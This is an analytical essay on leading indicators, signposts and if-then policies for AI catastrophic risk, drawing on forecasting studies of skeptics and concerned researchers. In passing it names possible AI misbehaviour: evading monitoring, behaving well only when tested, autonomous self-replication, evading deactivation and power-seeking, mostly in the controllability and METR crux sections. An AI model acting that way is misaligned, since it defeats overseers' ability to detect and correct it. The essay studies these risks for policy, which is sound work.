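# Leading indicators and if-then policies for when a relied-upon reason to expect low AI risk fails

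## The reasons for expecting low risk, and how one could see them fail

Artificial intelligence (AI) could in principle cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills millions of people, ends in human extinction or leaves people unable to steer their own future. Researchers' estimates of the chance range from well below one percent to above one half. Many of the low estimates rest on a single optimistic claim, such as that technical progress will stall before AI systems become dangerous. There are often good reasons for these claims, but they could still turn out to be false, and there may be signs of this before any harm occurs. Researchers with high and low estimates have both tried to identify *leading indicators*, which are measurable quantities that change early enough for people to act before the harm, and to attach *if-then policies* to them, which set the response in advance.

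### Estimates that rest on one claim

A *defeater* is a claim that, if true, would block every proposed route to AI catastrophe at once. The claim that terrorists could not build a virus with an AI system's help is not a defeater, because it would block only one route. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes a defeater called a "technical plateau", in which the science proves too hard and nobody ever builds an extremely powerful system. They use the term in a strong sense that rules out both a system that terrorists could use to destroy humanity and a system that could do so by itself.

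Resting a low risk estimate on such a claim is an old problem in risk assessment, because the claim may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied safety reports on particle-physics experiments and pointed out that a report gives the probability of disaster only if its main argument is correct. The full probability also includes the chance that the argument is wrong, multiplied by the chance of disaster in that case. When the reported risk is tiny, this second part can be much larger than the first. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and concludes that the upper bound on its total risk comes mostly from the chance that the safety assessment contains a flaw. Flaws are fairly common even in good journals. The same work cites a finding that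 one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flawed statistical results.

If a low risk estimate rests on a single reason, losing that reason may make the risk hundreds of times higher. An estimate that rests on several reasons can rise much less when one fails. Cappelen and colleagues list four ways humanity might survive (a technical plateau, a ban on research, AI systems with compatible goals, and reliable oversight) and multiply the chances that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives each a 90% chance of working gets a 0.01% chance of destruction. Without one of the four, the figure is 0.1%, which is ten times higher but still small. If all four are included but each has only a 10% chance of working, the figure is about 66%.

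Cappelen and colleagues' framing favors the concerned side because it makes the skeptic defend each way of surviving instead of finding flaws in a story of doom. They consider this one of its advantages. A skeptic can reject that burden of proof, but one of the paper's calculations is still hard to avoid. Someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful, and who puts the total risk below 5%, must also think that humanity would have more than a 75% chance of surviving extremely powerful AI.

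### Four common defeaters

*Progress stalls.* In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent wrote that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all". Another compared forecasts of AI progress with extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, until transistors were smaller than physics allows. If this view is right, extra computing power and data will bring smaller and smaller gains, and performance on long, unfamiliar tasks will flatten and stay flat. Steady or accelerating gains on such tasks would count against it. So would AI systems taking over a growing share of AI research, because faster research could offset shrinking returns. Cappelen and colleagues add that arguments from scarce training data or the limits of language models apply to the next few decades, and that a temporary stall would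 only delay progress.

*AI spreads slowly.* In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that products, habits, organizations and laws change at their own pace however good the models become. If they are right, there will be a long gap between what models can do and what people let them do, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. Rapid adoption with little human review in hospitals, banks or power grids would be evidence against this view. So would serious harm from a system that only its developer was using. Customer surveys would miss that kind of deployment.

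*Institutions adapt in time.* On this view, governments, courts, insurers and companies will notice and correct problems before they become catastrophic. If so, a working rule should follow soon after the first serious incident of a given kind. Repeated incidents with no change in practice would be evidence against this view, as would rules that nobody has the staff to enforce. The view is in some tension with the previous defeater. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "resilience", meaning nimble reaction to harms nobody can foresee. They also cite air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, as an example of how hard institutions are to reform. Anyone who relies on both claims needs institutions to be slow to adopt AI but quick to guard against it, which is a possible but rather specific combination.

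*Models stay controllable.* If this holds, developers can detect and stop misbehavior, and safeguards improve at least as fast as abilities do. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI systems without first giving them the right goals, and without a scientific breakthrough. Cappelen and colleagues disagree because oversight depends on fallible parts, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small chances of failure add up over many systems and years. Models that slip past monitoring, or that behave well only when tested, would be evidence for their view, particularly if this happened more often as models grew more capable.

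### What one signal does to an estimate

A small calculation shows how an observation should move someone who relies on a defeater. All the inputs are illustrative.

Suppose a skeptic is 95% confident that a defeater holds. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% if it holds and 20% if it fails. Her overall estimate is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%. Over nine-tenths of that comes from the 5% chance that the defeater fails.

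Suppose a signal has an 80% chance of appearing if the defeater is failing and a 10% chance if it holds. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the defeater fails in 50, and the signal appears in 40 of those. It holds in the other 950, and the signal appears in 95 of those. The defeater therefore fails in 40 of the 135 worlds with the signal, or about 30%. Seeing the signal raises her estimate of the total risk to about 6%.

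| | Chance that the defeater fails | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 5% | 1.1% |
| Signal appears | 30% | 6.0% |
| Signal does not appear | 1.2% | 0.3% |

After the signal, she still thinks her defeater is sound by more than two to one, but she has changed her mind about the risk. A policy that waited for her to give up the defeater would therefore act too late even in her own judgment. The last row shows that a skeptic also gains from agreeing to look for the signal, because if it doesn't appear, the concerned side owes her a concession.

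The 20% chance of catastrophe if the defeater fails matters as much as the signal. A second skeptic who puts that chance at only 1% starts with a risk estimate of about 0.15% and, after the same signal and the same update, ends below 0.4%. His *crux*, the question whose answer would change his estimate of the risk, is not whether the defeater holds, so no amount of evidence about the defeater will bring the two skeptics' estimates together.

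### Signposts

Military planners faced this problem before AI researchers did. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army as the Cold War ended and forecasts based on current trends lost their value. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and identify which could plausibly fail within the planning period. They then define signposts that would show an assumption weakening, "shaping actions" to keep it from failing, and "hedging actions" to prepare in case it fails anyway.

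Only important assumptions deserve this effort. In assumption-based planning, an assumption is important if its negation would force significant changes in the plan. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations and spent heavily on preparing to do so, but this assumption was not important, because the plan would have survived fighting alone. The assumption that its long-range weapons would work was important, because the plan would have been in serious trouble if they had not. Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* renamed important assumptions "load-bearing". A defeater is a load-bearing assumption in someone's estimate of AI risk.

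Signposts work best when they track the early causes of a failure. Dewar and colleagues retell a case from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the North Atlantic on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. An informal European limit on Soviet gas helped to hold prices up, and a political thaw could end it. Shell's planners therefore watched for people who might lead a Soviet reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. The evidence for the method is thin, since this is a success story that planners told afterwards, and the account gives no details of what Shell did once the signpost appeared. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method.

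Their less flattering example is more relevant to AI. At an Army workshop, participants looked for signs that the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman. One UN intervention would not be enough to show this, and neither would interventions in three of the next four conflicts. Technical assumptions were easier to monitor, because a weapons demonstration is visible and the time needed to field the weapon is roughly known. If the same is true of AI, a stall in progress should be much easier to monitor than the claim that institutions will adapt.

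### Four tests of a good indicator

A good indicator gives different results depending on whether the reason for expecting low risk holds or fails. It gives them early and is hard to game, and both sides accept it before they see the results.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed a way to measure how well an indicator discriminates between outcomes. Tetlock is a psychologist known for forecasting tournaments, which reward people for accurate probabilities. Earlier tournaments scored forecasts of short-run events whether or not those events were precursors of anything, and the paper called for a new kind that would reward people for finding early-warning indicators. To calculate its proposed measure, the "Evidence Ratio", a panel of forecasters estimates the chance of a long-run outcome twice, once supposing that some earlier event happens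 and once supposing that it does not. The ratio is the gap between the two average estimates divided by the typical spread of opinion within each. A high ratio means that the event would shift the forecasters' estimates and bring them closer together.

In their invented example, the event is an AI system scoring above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030. The chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if this happens and 10% if it does not. By contrast, the chance of such growth is 15% whether or not the Red Sox win the World Series, so that question has a ratio near zero. The ratio measures what forecasters *expect* to be informative, and a panel can share a mistake, but it is still a better filter than one person's sense of what is relevant. In a 2023 study, skeptical and concerned forecasters looked for questions that would be informative in this way about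 their disagreement.

An indicator's usefulness depends on how likely it is to occur as well as how strong it is. Karger and colleagues observe that a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would dramatically raise the odds of nuclear extinction, but they put its probability below one in 100,000. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are far more likely but would change those odds much less. Useful indicators lie somewhere between these two. They should also not all have the same cause. If the skeptic in the earlier calculation saw a second, independent signal of equal strength, her estimate of the chance of failure would rise from 30% to 77%. If the second signal merely repeated the first, her estimate should hardly change.

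Whether a signal comes early enough depends on how long the response takes. *Lead time* is the interval between the signal and the event it warns of, and Dewar and colleagues compare it with the time an action needs to take effect. Planners can wait for the warning if it will come soon enough. If it will not, and nobody could act fast enough after the failure either, they should consider acting now. A two-year lead is enough for a company that needs six months to tighten its security, but too short for a legislature that needs four years to pass a law.

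RAND requires a signpost to be genuine as well as unambiguous because signposts can be gamed. A developer can train a model to do well on a famous benchmark, or skip a test that might give alarming results. A government can pass a rule and never enforce it. Measures that are hard to fake, such as what customers pay for or what inspectors find, are more reliable.

Both sides need to accept a test before the result is known, because otherwise either can explain away an awkward result. They also have to agree on the measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that they and their opponents disagree even about things that can be observed today, such as how fast AI is spreading.

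### False alarms and missed alarms

An indicator can pass all four tests and still mislead. In the worked example, the signal is eight times more likely to appear when the defeater fails than when it holds, yet 95 of its 135 appearances are false alarms because failure was unlikely in the first place. There are also 10 missed alarms, worlds where the defeater fails but the signal does not appear.

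A stricter standard reduces false alarms but increases missed alarms. If people waited for a stronger sign that appears in half of the failing worlds and 2% of the sound ones, false alarms would drop from 95 to 19 and missed alarms would rise from 10 to 25. Which standard is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false alarm may delay a useful product and make the next warning less credible, while a missed alarm leaves people unprepared for a 20% risk of catastrophe. It makes sense to respond to a noisy signal with small, reversible steps, such as extra testing or reporting, and to keep more burdensome measures for stronger evidence.

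### Two kinds of trigger

An indicator becomes a *trigger* when someone decides in advance which observation will set off a stated response. A *capability trigger* concerns something a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. In his framework for if-then commitments, Holden Karnofsky calls such an ability a "tripwire capability". A *premise trigger* concerns evidence that a defeater is failing, whether or not any dangerous ability has appeared. Such evidence could include a steep rise in the share of AI research done by AI systems, or hospitals handing decisions to new models within weeks of release.

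A capability trigger can go off without undermining a skeptic's reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their guide after many readers, disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 model, had warmed to their view, and they told these readers that they had misunderstood it. Their forecast of slow impact never depended on progress in capabilities stalling, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. By that standard, only a premise trigger, one based on the speed of deployment or the strength of outside controls, can test their view. They also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly, which is a reason not to count on a gradual warning.

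Capability tests can still serve as a first stage of monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early-warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. They think such abilities are necessary for large effects but not always sufficient, and they accept that reaching them would test their claims about slow adoption much more severely. Dewar and colleagues allowed for this approach, in which planners start watching one signpost after they observe another.

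Capability triggers are easier to act on than premise triggers. A company can test its own model before release and hold it back if the results are worrying. Evidence that AI is spreading faster than expected comes from statistics that people will dispute, and no single organization is responsible for responding. Dewar and colleagues wanted planners to name who would watch each signpost, but a premise trigger also needs someone with the authority to respond.

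## What skeptical and concerned forecasters said would change their minds

In April and May 2023, the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute asked people with very different estimates of AI risk to work out together what evidence would change their minds. In this method, called *adversarial collaboration*, opponents show that they can state each other's views fairly, then agree in advance on what results should bring each side closer to the other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

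The institute had held a large tournament on risks to humanity in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other's arguments, so the new project gave a smaller group more time to do so.

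### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts, and all had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organizers expected each to put that chance above 10%.

Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a fall in population below one million (or in world output below $1 trillion a year) that lasts at least a million years. A disaster that killed 99% of people would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

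The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and organizers produced about 250 ideas. The organizers turned the best into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four that they studied for about an hour. All but one of the questions would have an answer by 2030.

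For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the risk of catastrophe if it was. The researchers then calculated the risk if the answer was no. They could do this because the two risk estimates, weighted by the chances of yes and no, must average to the participant's current estimate.

### How to score a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues combine the strength of a crux and its likelihood in a measure called *value of information* (VOI). Let p be a person's current estimate of the risk, c the chance of a yes, and p₁ and p₀ the estimates after a yes and a no. Then:

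VOI = c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p)

D(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. The researchers chose a logarithmic scale because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%, but the formula still scores the second change almost nine times higher.

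*Value of discrimination* (VOD) measures how much an answer should shrink the disagreement between two people. Their disagreement S is the divergence taken in both directions, S(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a), where a and b are their estimates. VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement they should expect once the answer is known:

VOD = S(a, b) − [c × S(a₁, b₁) + (1 − c) × S(a₀, b₀)]

Here c is a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a yes, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. If VOD is positive, the crux is "convergent". If it is negative, the two people should expect their disagreement to grow.

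The strongest convergent crux was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves autonomously, acquire resources effectively and evade deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The report gives the forecasts of one skeptic and one concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael. They are the median pair when the 121 possible pairs are ranked by the share of their disagreement that the answer to this question should remove.

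| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% |

With base-10 logarithms, D for Yael is 0.0066 after a yes and 0.0016 after a no. Yael's VOI is therefore 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016, or 0.0032. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would give Yael a VOI of 0.234, so this question provides about 1.4% of the maximum. Blake's VOI is roughly 4,000 times smaller than Yael's.

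The pair's disagreement S is now 0.493. It would rise to 0.696 after a yes and fall to 0.401 after a no, and their combined chance of a yes is 22.2%. The expected disagreement is therefore about 0.466, a drop of just over 5%, which matches the published 5.35% apart from rounding.

Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to percentage points by taking 5.35% of the 22.7-point gap, which gives a reduction of 1.2 points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives an expected fall of only 1.0 point. If the answer were yes, Blake and Yael would be 30.3 points apart, further than they are now, because Yael's estimate would jump and Blake's would hardly move. The expected convergence comes from the more likely case, in which nobody finds these abilities by 2030 and Yael becomes less worried.

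### What each group wanted to know

The table gives the median forecasts for the strongest cruxes. "Alignment" here means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Each figure is a separate median, often from a different person, so a row's numbers may not average to the group's overall estimate.

| Question (by 2030) | Chance of yes: concerned / skeptics | Risk if yes: concerned / skeptics | Risk if no: concerned / skeptics |
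|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar project finds that leading models can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1.0% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament gives at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1.0% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
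| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are officially at war with each other for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution to it | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% | 23.8% / 0.10% |
| Top superforecasters give over a 90% chance that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 0.75% | 25% / 0.19% |
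| An AI system has autonomously and intentionally changed or heavily influenced an election result | 2% / 0.3% | 20% / 1.0% | 20.9% / 0.10% |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy its own AI system, which cost at least $10 million, after the system seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.20% | 17.8% / 0.12% |
| The computing power needed for the best performance in a major AI field falls 100-fold within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.30% | 23.1% / 0.10% |

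Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, those people were the five alignment researchers, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question would not change their estimates at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason peers mattered so much is that their changing their minds would indicate surprising new evidence. If so, such changes are a poor leading indicator, because the evidence that persuaded the peers would have come first.

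Beyond this, the two groups' lists of top questions had nothing in common. The concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment, and the skeptics about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Many skeptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone and distrusted long theoretical arguments, so a demonstration would persuade them more than a proof.

Some popular indicators would do little to change forecasters' minds. The answers to six questions would not change either group's median estimate of the risk. These included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before deployment. A large cyberattack would also have little effect. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, a skeptic who saw a 15% chance of a breach that killed or injured at least 100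 people before 2030. Eve's estimate of the risk would be 3% whether or not it happened.

Explosive economic growth would be a poor trigger for policy because participants disagreed about whether it would mean more or less risk from AI. It otherwise looked like an excellent indicator. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. Every skeptic's forecast was lower than every concerned participant's. For the concerned group, this question had a higher VOI than any that would resolve by 2030. But if such growth occurred, ten participants would raise their estimate of the risk, since an AI system that valuable could also be dangerous, and eight would lower it, since people would evidently have kept the system under control. The other four would not change their estimate.

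### Why the groups stayed apart

The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small change was partly due to events outside the project. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than expected after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023.

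Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a survey after the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's list for the other side closely resembled that side's own list. Scholars who collaborate with their opponents also often keep their original beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported some updating, 24% reported none, and the rest said it was complicated.

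The skeptics expected AI progress to continue. They gave a median 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. They expected low risk because they thought that the last few percent of tasks might need humans for a long time, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely. The median skeptic gave that last possibility a 20% chance, compared with 4% in the concerned group. The skeptics' risk estimates therefore depend little on whether AI progress plateaus, but rapid deployment would challenge them directly.

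The two groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in human well-being. The median concerned participant put the chance of at least one of these in the next thousand years at 40%, and the median skeptic put it at 30%. Most of the concerned group's probability fell before 2100 (35%, against 7.6% for the skeptics). The skeptics put 20% on the period after 2200, compared with the concerned group's 1%. The median concerned participant gave 2045 as the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median skeptic gave 2450.

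The researchers suggest that these dates reflect general views about how the world works. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to large animals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. An observation made by 2030 would have to be very strong evidence to overturn either starting point. The strict definition of catastrophe explains only part of the gap, because when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics.

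### The cruxes since 2023

Most of the questions remain open until 2030, although a yes could settle some of them earlier. AI models have become much better at acting on their own since 2023, but the METR question requires an evaluator to conclude that they have all three abilities, so evidence of one or two does not settle it. The third ability, evading deactivation, is also vaguely defined. It might only require renting servers from several cloud companies, or it might require breaking into a secured computing cluster, which is far harder. Unless the two sides agree on which counts, they could accept the same test result and still disagree about whether the answer was yes.

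Another question concerned AI's own skill at forecasting, and its status is disputed. In February 2026 the institute published a survey that asked superforecasters when AI would beat them. Good Judgment objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the full report differs greatly from the institute's summary. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer. AI reaching the specified skill would make little difference to the concerned group, whose median estimate of the risk was 26% if it did and 21% if it did not.

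Governments have also moved closer to controlling access to models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that on June 12, 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This doesn't resolve the 2023 question about mandatory testing, because the order came after the models' release and did not require tests. In 2023, the median forecast on that question was 80% in the concerned group and 10% among the skeptics. That gap makes the question a useful test of which group understands AI policy better, but both groups had said the answer would not change their estimates of the risk.

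*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, so neither side can yet claim that the other should defer to it. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it plans to check, as more questions resolve by 2030, whether the more accurate forecasters hold different views about long-term risk. The institute also regularly surveys a larger panel, whose 2026 forecasts of the length of task that AI can complete appear in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

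### How far to trust the numbers

Twenty-two people are too few to rank 33 questions reliably. Rosenberg and colleagues found that only a few rankings were robust to their analysis of uncertainty, though these included most of the concerned group's top cruxes. The organizers chose people who strongly disagreed, so the study left out anyone with intermediate views. Recruitment of the concerned group began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that paid for the project, and those participants may share assumptions that other worried researchers do not. Most of the extra teaching was for the skeptics, who received reading on the case for concern and had three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. This makes it more striking that they didn't change their minds.

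The forecasts were unstable. Participants answered two almost identically worded versions of the METR question, first in about ten minutes and later in about an hour. The median skeptic put the risk after a yes at 0.25% in the quick version and 1% in the longer one. Another question, also asked in two versions, was about AI killing growing numbers of people in separate incidents. The median concerned participant put the risk after a yes at 37% in the quick version and 17% in the longer one. The estimate after a no was about 23%, so a yes implied more risk than a no in the quick version but less in the longer one. One possible explanation is that the longer version gave people time to consider how governments would react to such disasters, but a policy needs a firmer basis than these forecasts.

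Another problem is that few people can reliably tell tiny probabilities apart. Blake's whole contribution to the calculation above depends on the difference between 0.196% and 0.22%. The skeptics' first estimates ran from one in a billion to 3%, a 30-million-fold range, while the medians of the two groups differed by a factor of 250. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, argues that probability may be the wrong tool here because uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. It gives the example of a die with a star on one side that you have seen, and possibly on three others. You can positively support a one in six chance of rolling a star, but you cannot rule out a chance of four in six. A skeptic's 0.1% could be the risk they can positively support, while a concerned researcher's 25% could be closer to the risk they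 cannot rule out.

### Policy when skeptics barely move

To be consistent, a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to seeing evidence that would raise her estimate to 1%, since otherwise her estimate should already be higher. Her VOI scores are low largely because her starting estimate is low, and some events would still alarm her. A yes on the METR question would multiply the median skeptic's estimate by ten. Rosenberg and colleagues call events like this "red flags", which would matter a great deal if they happened but have low VOI scores because skeptics think they are so unlikely.

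Red flags are more useful than high VOI scores for choosing triggers. Suppose a government adopts a safety rule that will cost $10 billion if METR reports a yes and nothing otherwise. The median skeptic gives a yes a 1% chance, so she expects the rule to cost $100 million, while the median concerned participant expects it to cost $2.5 billion. The skeptic can accept the rule at a low expected cost because she doubts it will ever apply. The rule also doesn't depend on the two sides converging. After a yes, Blake and Yael would disagree by more percentage points than before, but both would be more worried.

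This argument works only if a yes would move both sides in the same direction, but a few concerned participants said it would reassure them, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time. One skeptic, James, objected that a model might only barely pass the test and that people would respond to a yes by strengthening their safeguards. A trigger would have to specify how strong the abilities must be, and the first response could be to inspect the model more closely before doing anything more expensive.

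The rule also has to be worth adopting for someone whose estimate has risen only to 1%. Remarks by some skeptics suggest they would take a risk of that size seriously. One called a 1% risk high, and another wanted the same policy response to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. Disagreement about the probability may therefore matter less for policy than the gap suggests.

Skeptics may also change their minds more after several developments together than their answers to single questions suggest. The 2023 study didn't ask what participants would think if several cruxes all came out yes. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid. Those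 respondents were not the 2023 skeptics, and "rapid" meant AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, a far bigger change than a yes on any one crux. AI that capable would also be a late signal, because much of the time to prepare would already have passed.

The skeptic who began at one in a billion would not have changed that estimate even if the alignment researchers had halved theirs. Rules that need the support of someone so confident may have to be based on harms smaller than extinction, which forecasters agree about more. The median superforecaster in the 2026 survey gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. People who will never agree about extinction can still agree on what to measure and which precautions to take, as Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI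 2027* forecasting team tried to do in a joint statement in November 2025.

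## The authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology agree on what to watch

The joint statement grew out of a search for disagreements. In July 2025, CSET held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research, with guests from leading AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Thomas Larsen, one of the guests, had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and progress then speeds up sharply. Another guest, Sayash Kapoor, had written *AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan, which set out their forecast of slow impact. Both came out that April. Larsen, Kapoor and a third guest, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, looked for near-term questions on which the two camps held strong, opposing views, and were surprised to find none.

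Carlini then drafted a list of points the camps agreed on and revised it with Larsen, Kapoor, Narayanan and two more members of the *AI 2027* team, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. In November 2025, Asterisk published the result as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement.

Several of these concern *strong AGI* (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both camps think strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and they expect AI to behave like a normal technology until it does. Until then, they expect that when AI takes over one part of the research process, another part will hold progress back, and that industries will hand over tasks slowly as they learn to trust the systems.

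They mean different things by "probably". Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, so he gave it close to an even chance by then, while Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it any time soon. Suppose, for illustration, that strong AGI has a one-in-three chance of arriving before 2029 on the fast view and a one-in-a-hundred chance on the slow view. Someone who starts out thinking the two views equally likely should put 97% on the fast view if strong AGI arrives before 2029, but only 60% on the slow view if it doesn't. A few years without strong AGI would therefore do little to settle the dispute.

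### Signs that the slow view has failed

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this because they think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory alone, and that the systems would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit the pace. If strong AGI arrived more gradually, their framework might still be helpful.

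This condition would make a poor trigger because it gives no lead time. It also requires deployment, so it would miss systems that a company keeps internal, which *AI 2027* warns about.

An earlier sign would be *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that makes AI systems better. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They still don't consider it a crux, because they think the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems, where a system could not overcome them by improving its own design. Self-improvement would be weaker evidence for them than for the *AI 2027* team, who expect it to make abilities rise rapidly. But self-improvement could come years before strong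 AGI is in wide use, and in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to it.

The *AI 2027* team did not offer a matching condition for giving up their view. They have revised their forecasts, partly because of events and partly because they improved their forecasting model. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. But a median can keep moving back a few years at a time, and the Asterisk statement gives no date by which the fast view would count as wrong if strong AGI had not arrived.

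### Benchmarks that both sides expect AI to master

The AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology camps both think that by 2027 or 2028, AI could saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems and scoring rules, and it is saturated when AI systems match or beat human experts on all of it. The benchmarks in those reports include Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a system can fix reported faults in real software. Both camps think AI could also saturate all three versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles, and that one system could do all this without special tuning for each test.

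Narayanan and Kapoor would not change their minds if this happened, because they doubt that benchmarks measure the ability to do a job. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) explains this doubt in more detail. A benchmark task needs a precise specification and an automatic check of the result. Developers can train models on tasks with the same kind of check, and some platforms that host benchmarks are also used for training. Real work is often vague, depends on other people and has no automatic check. Software maintainers would reject many of the fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

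Benchmarks can also make AI look worse than it is. An agent (an AI system that acts on its own over many steps) may fail because a website asks it to prove it is human. Long tasks are also too expensive to run hundreds of times. Carlini spent about $20,000 to have Anthropic's Claude write one compiler, software that turns program code into instructions a computer can run.

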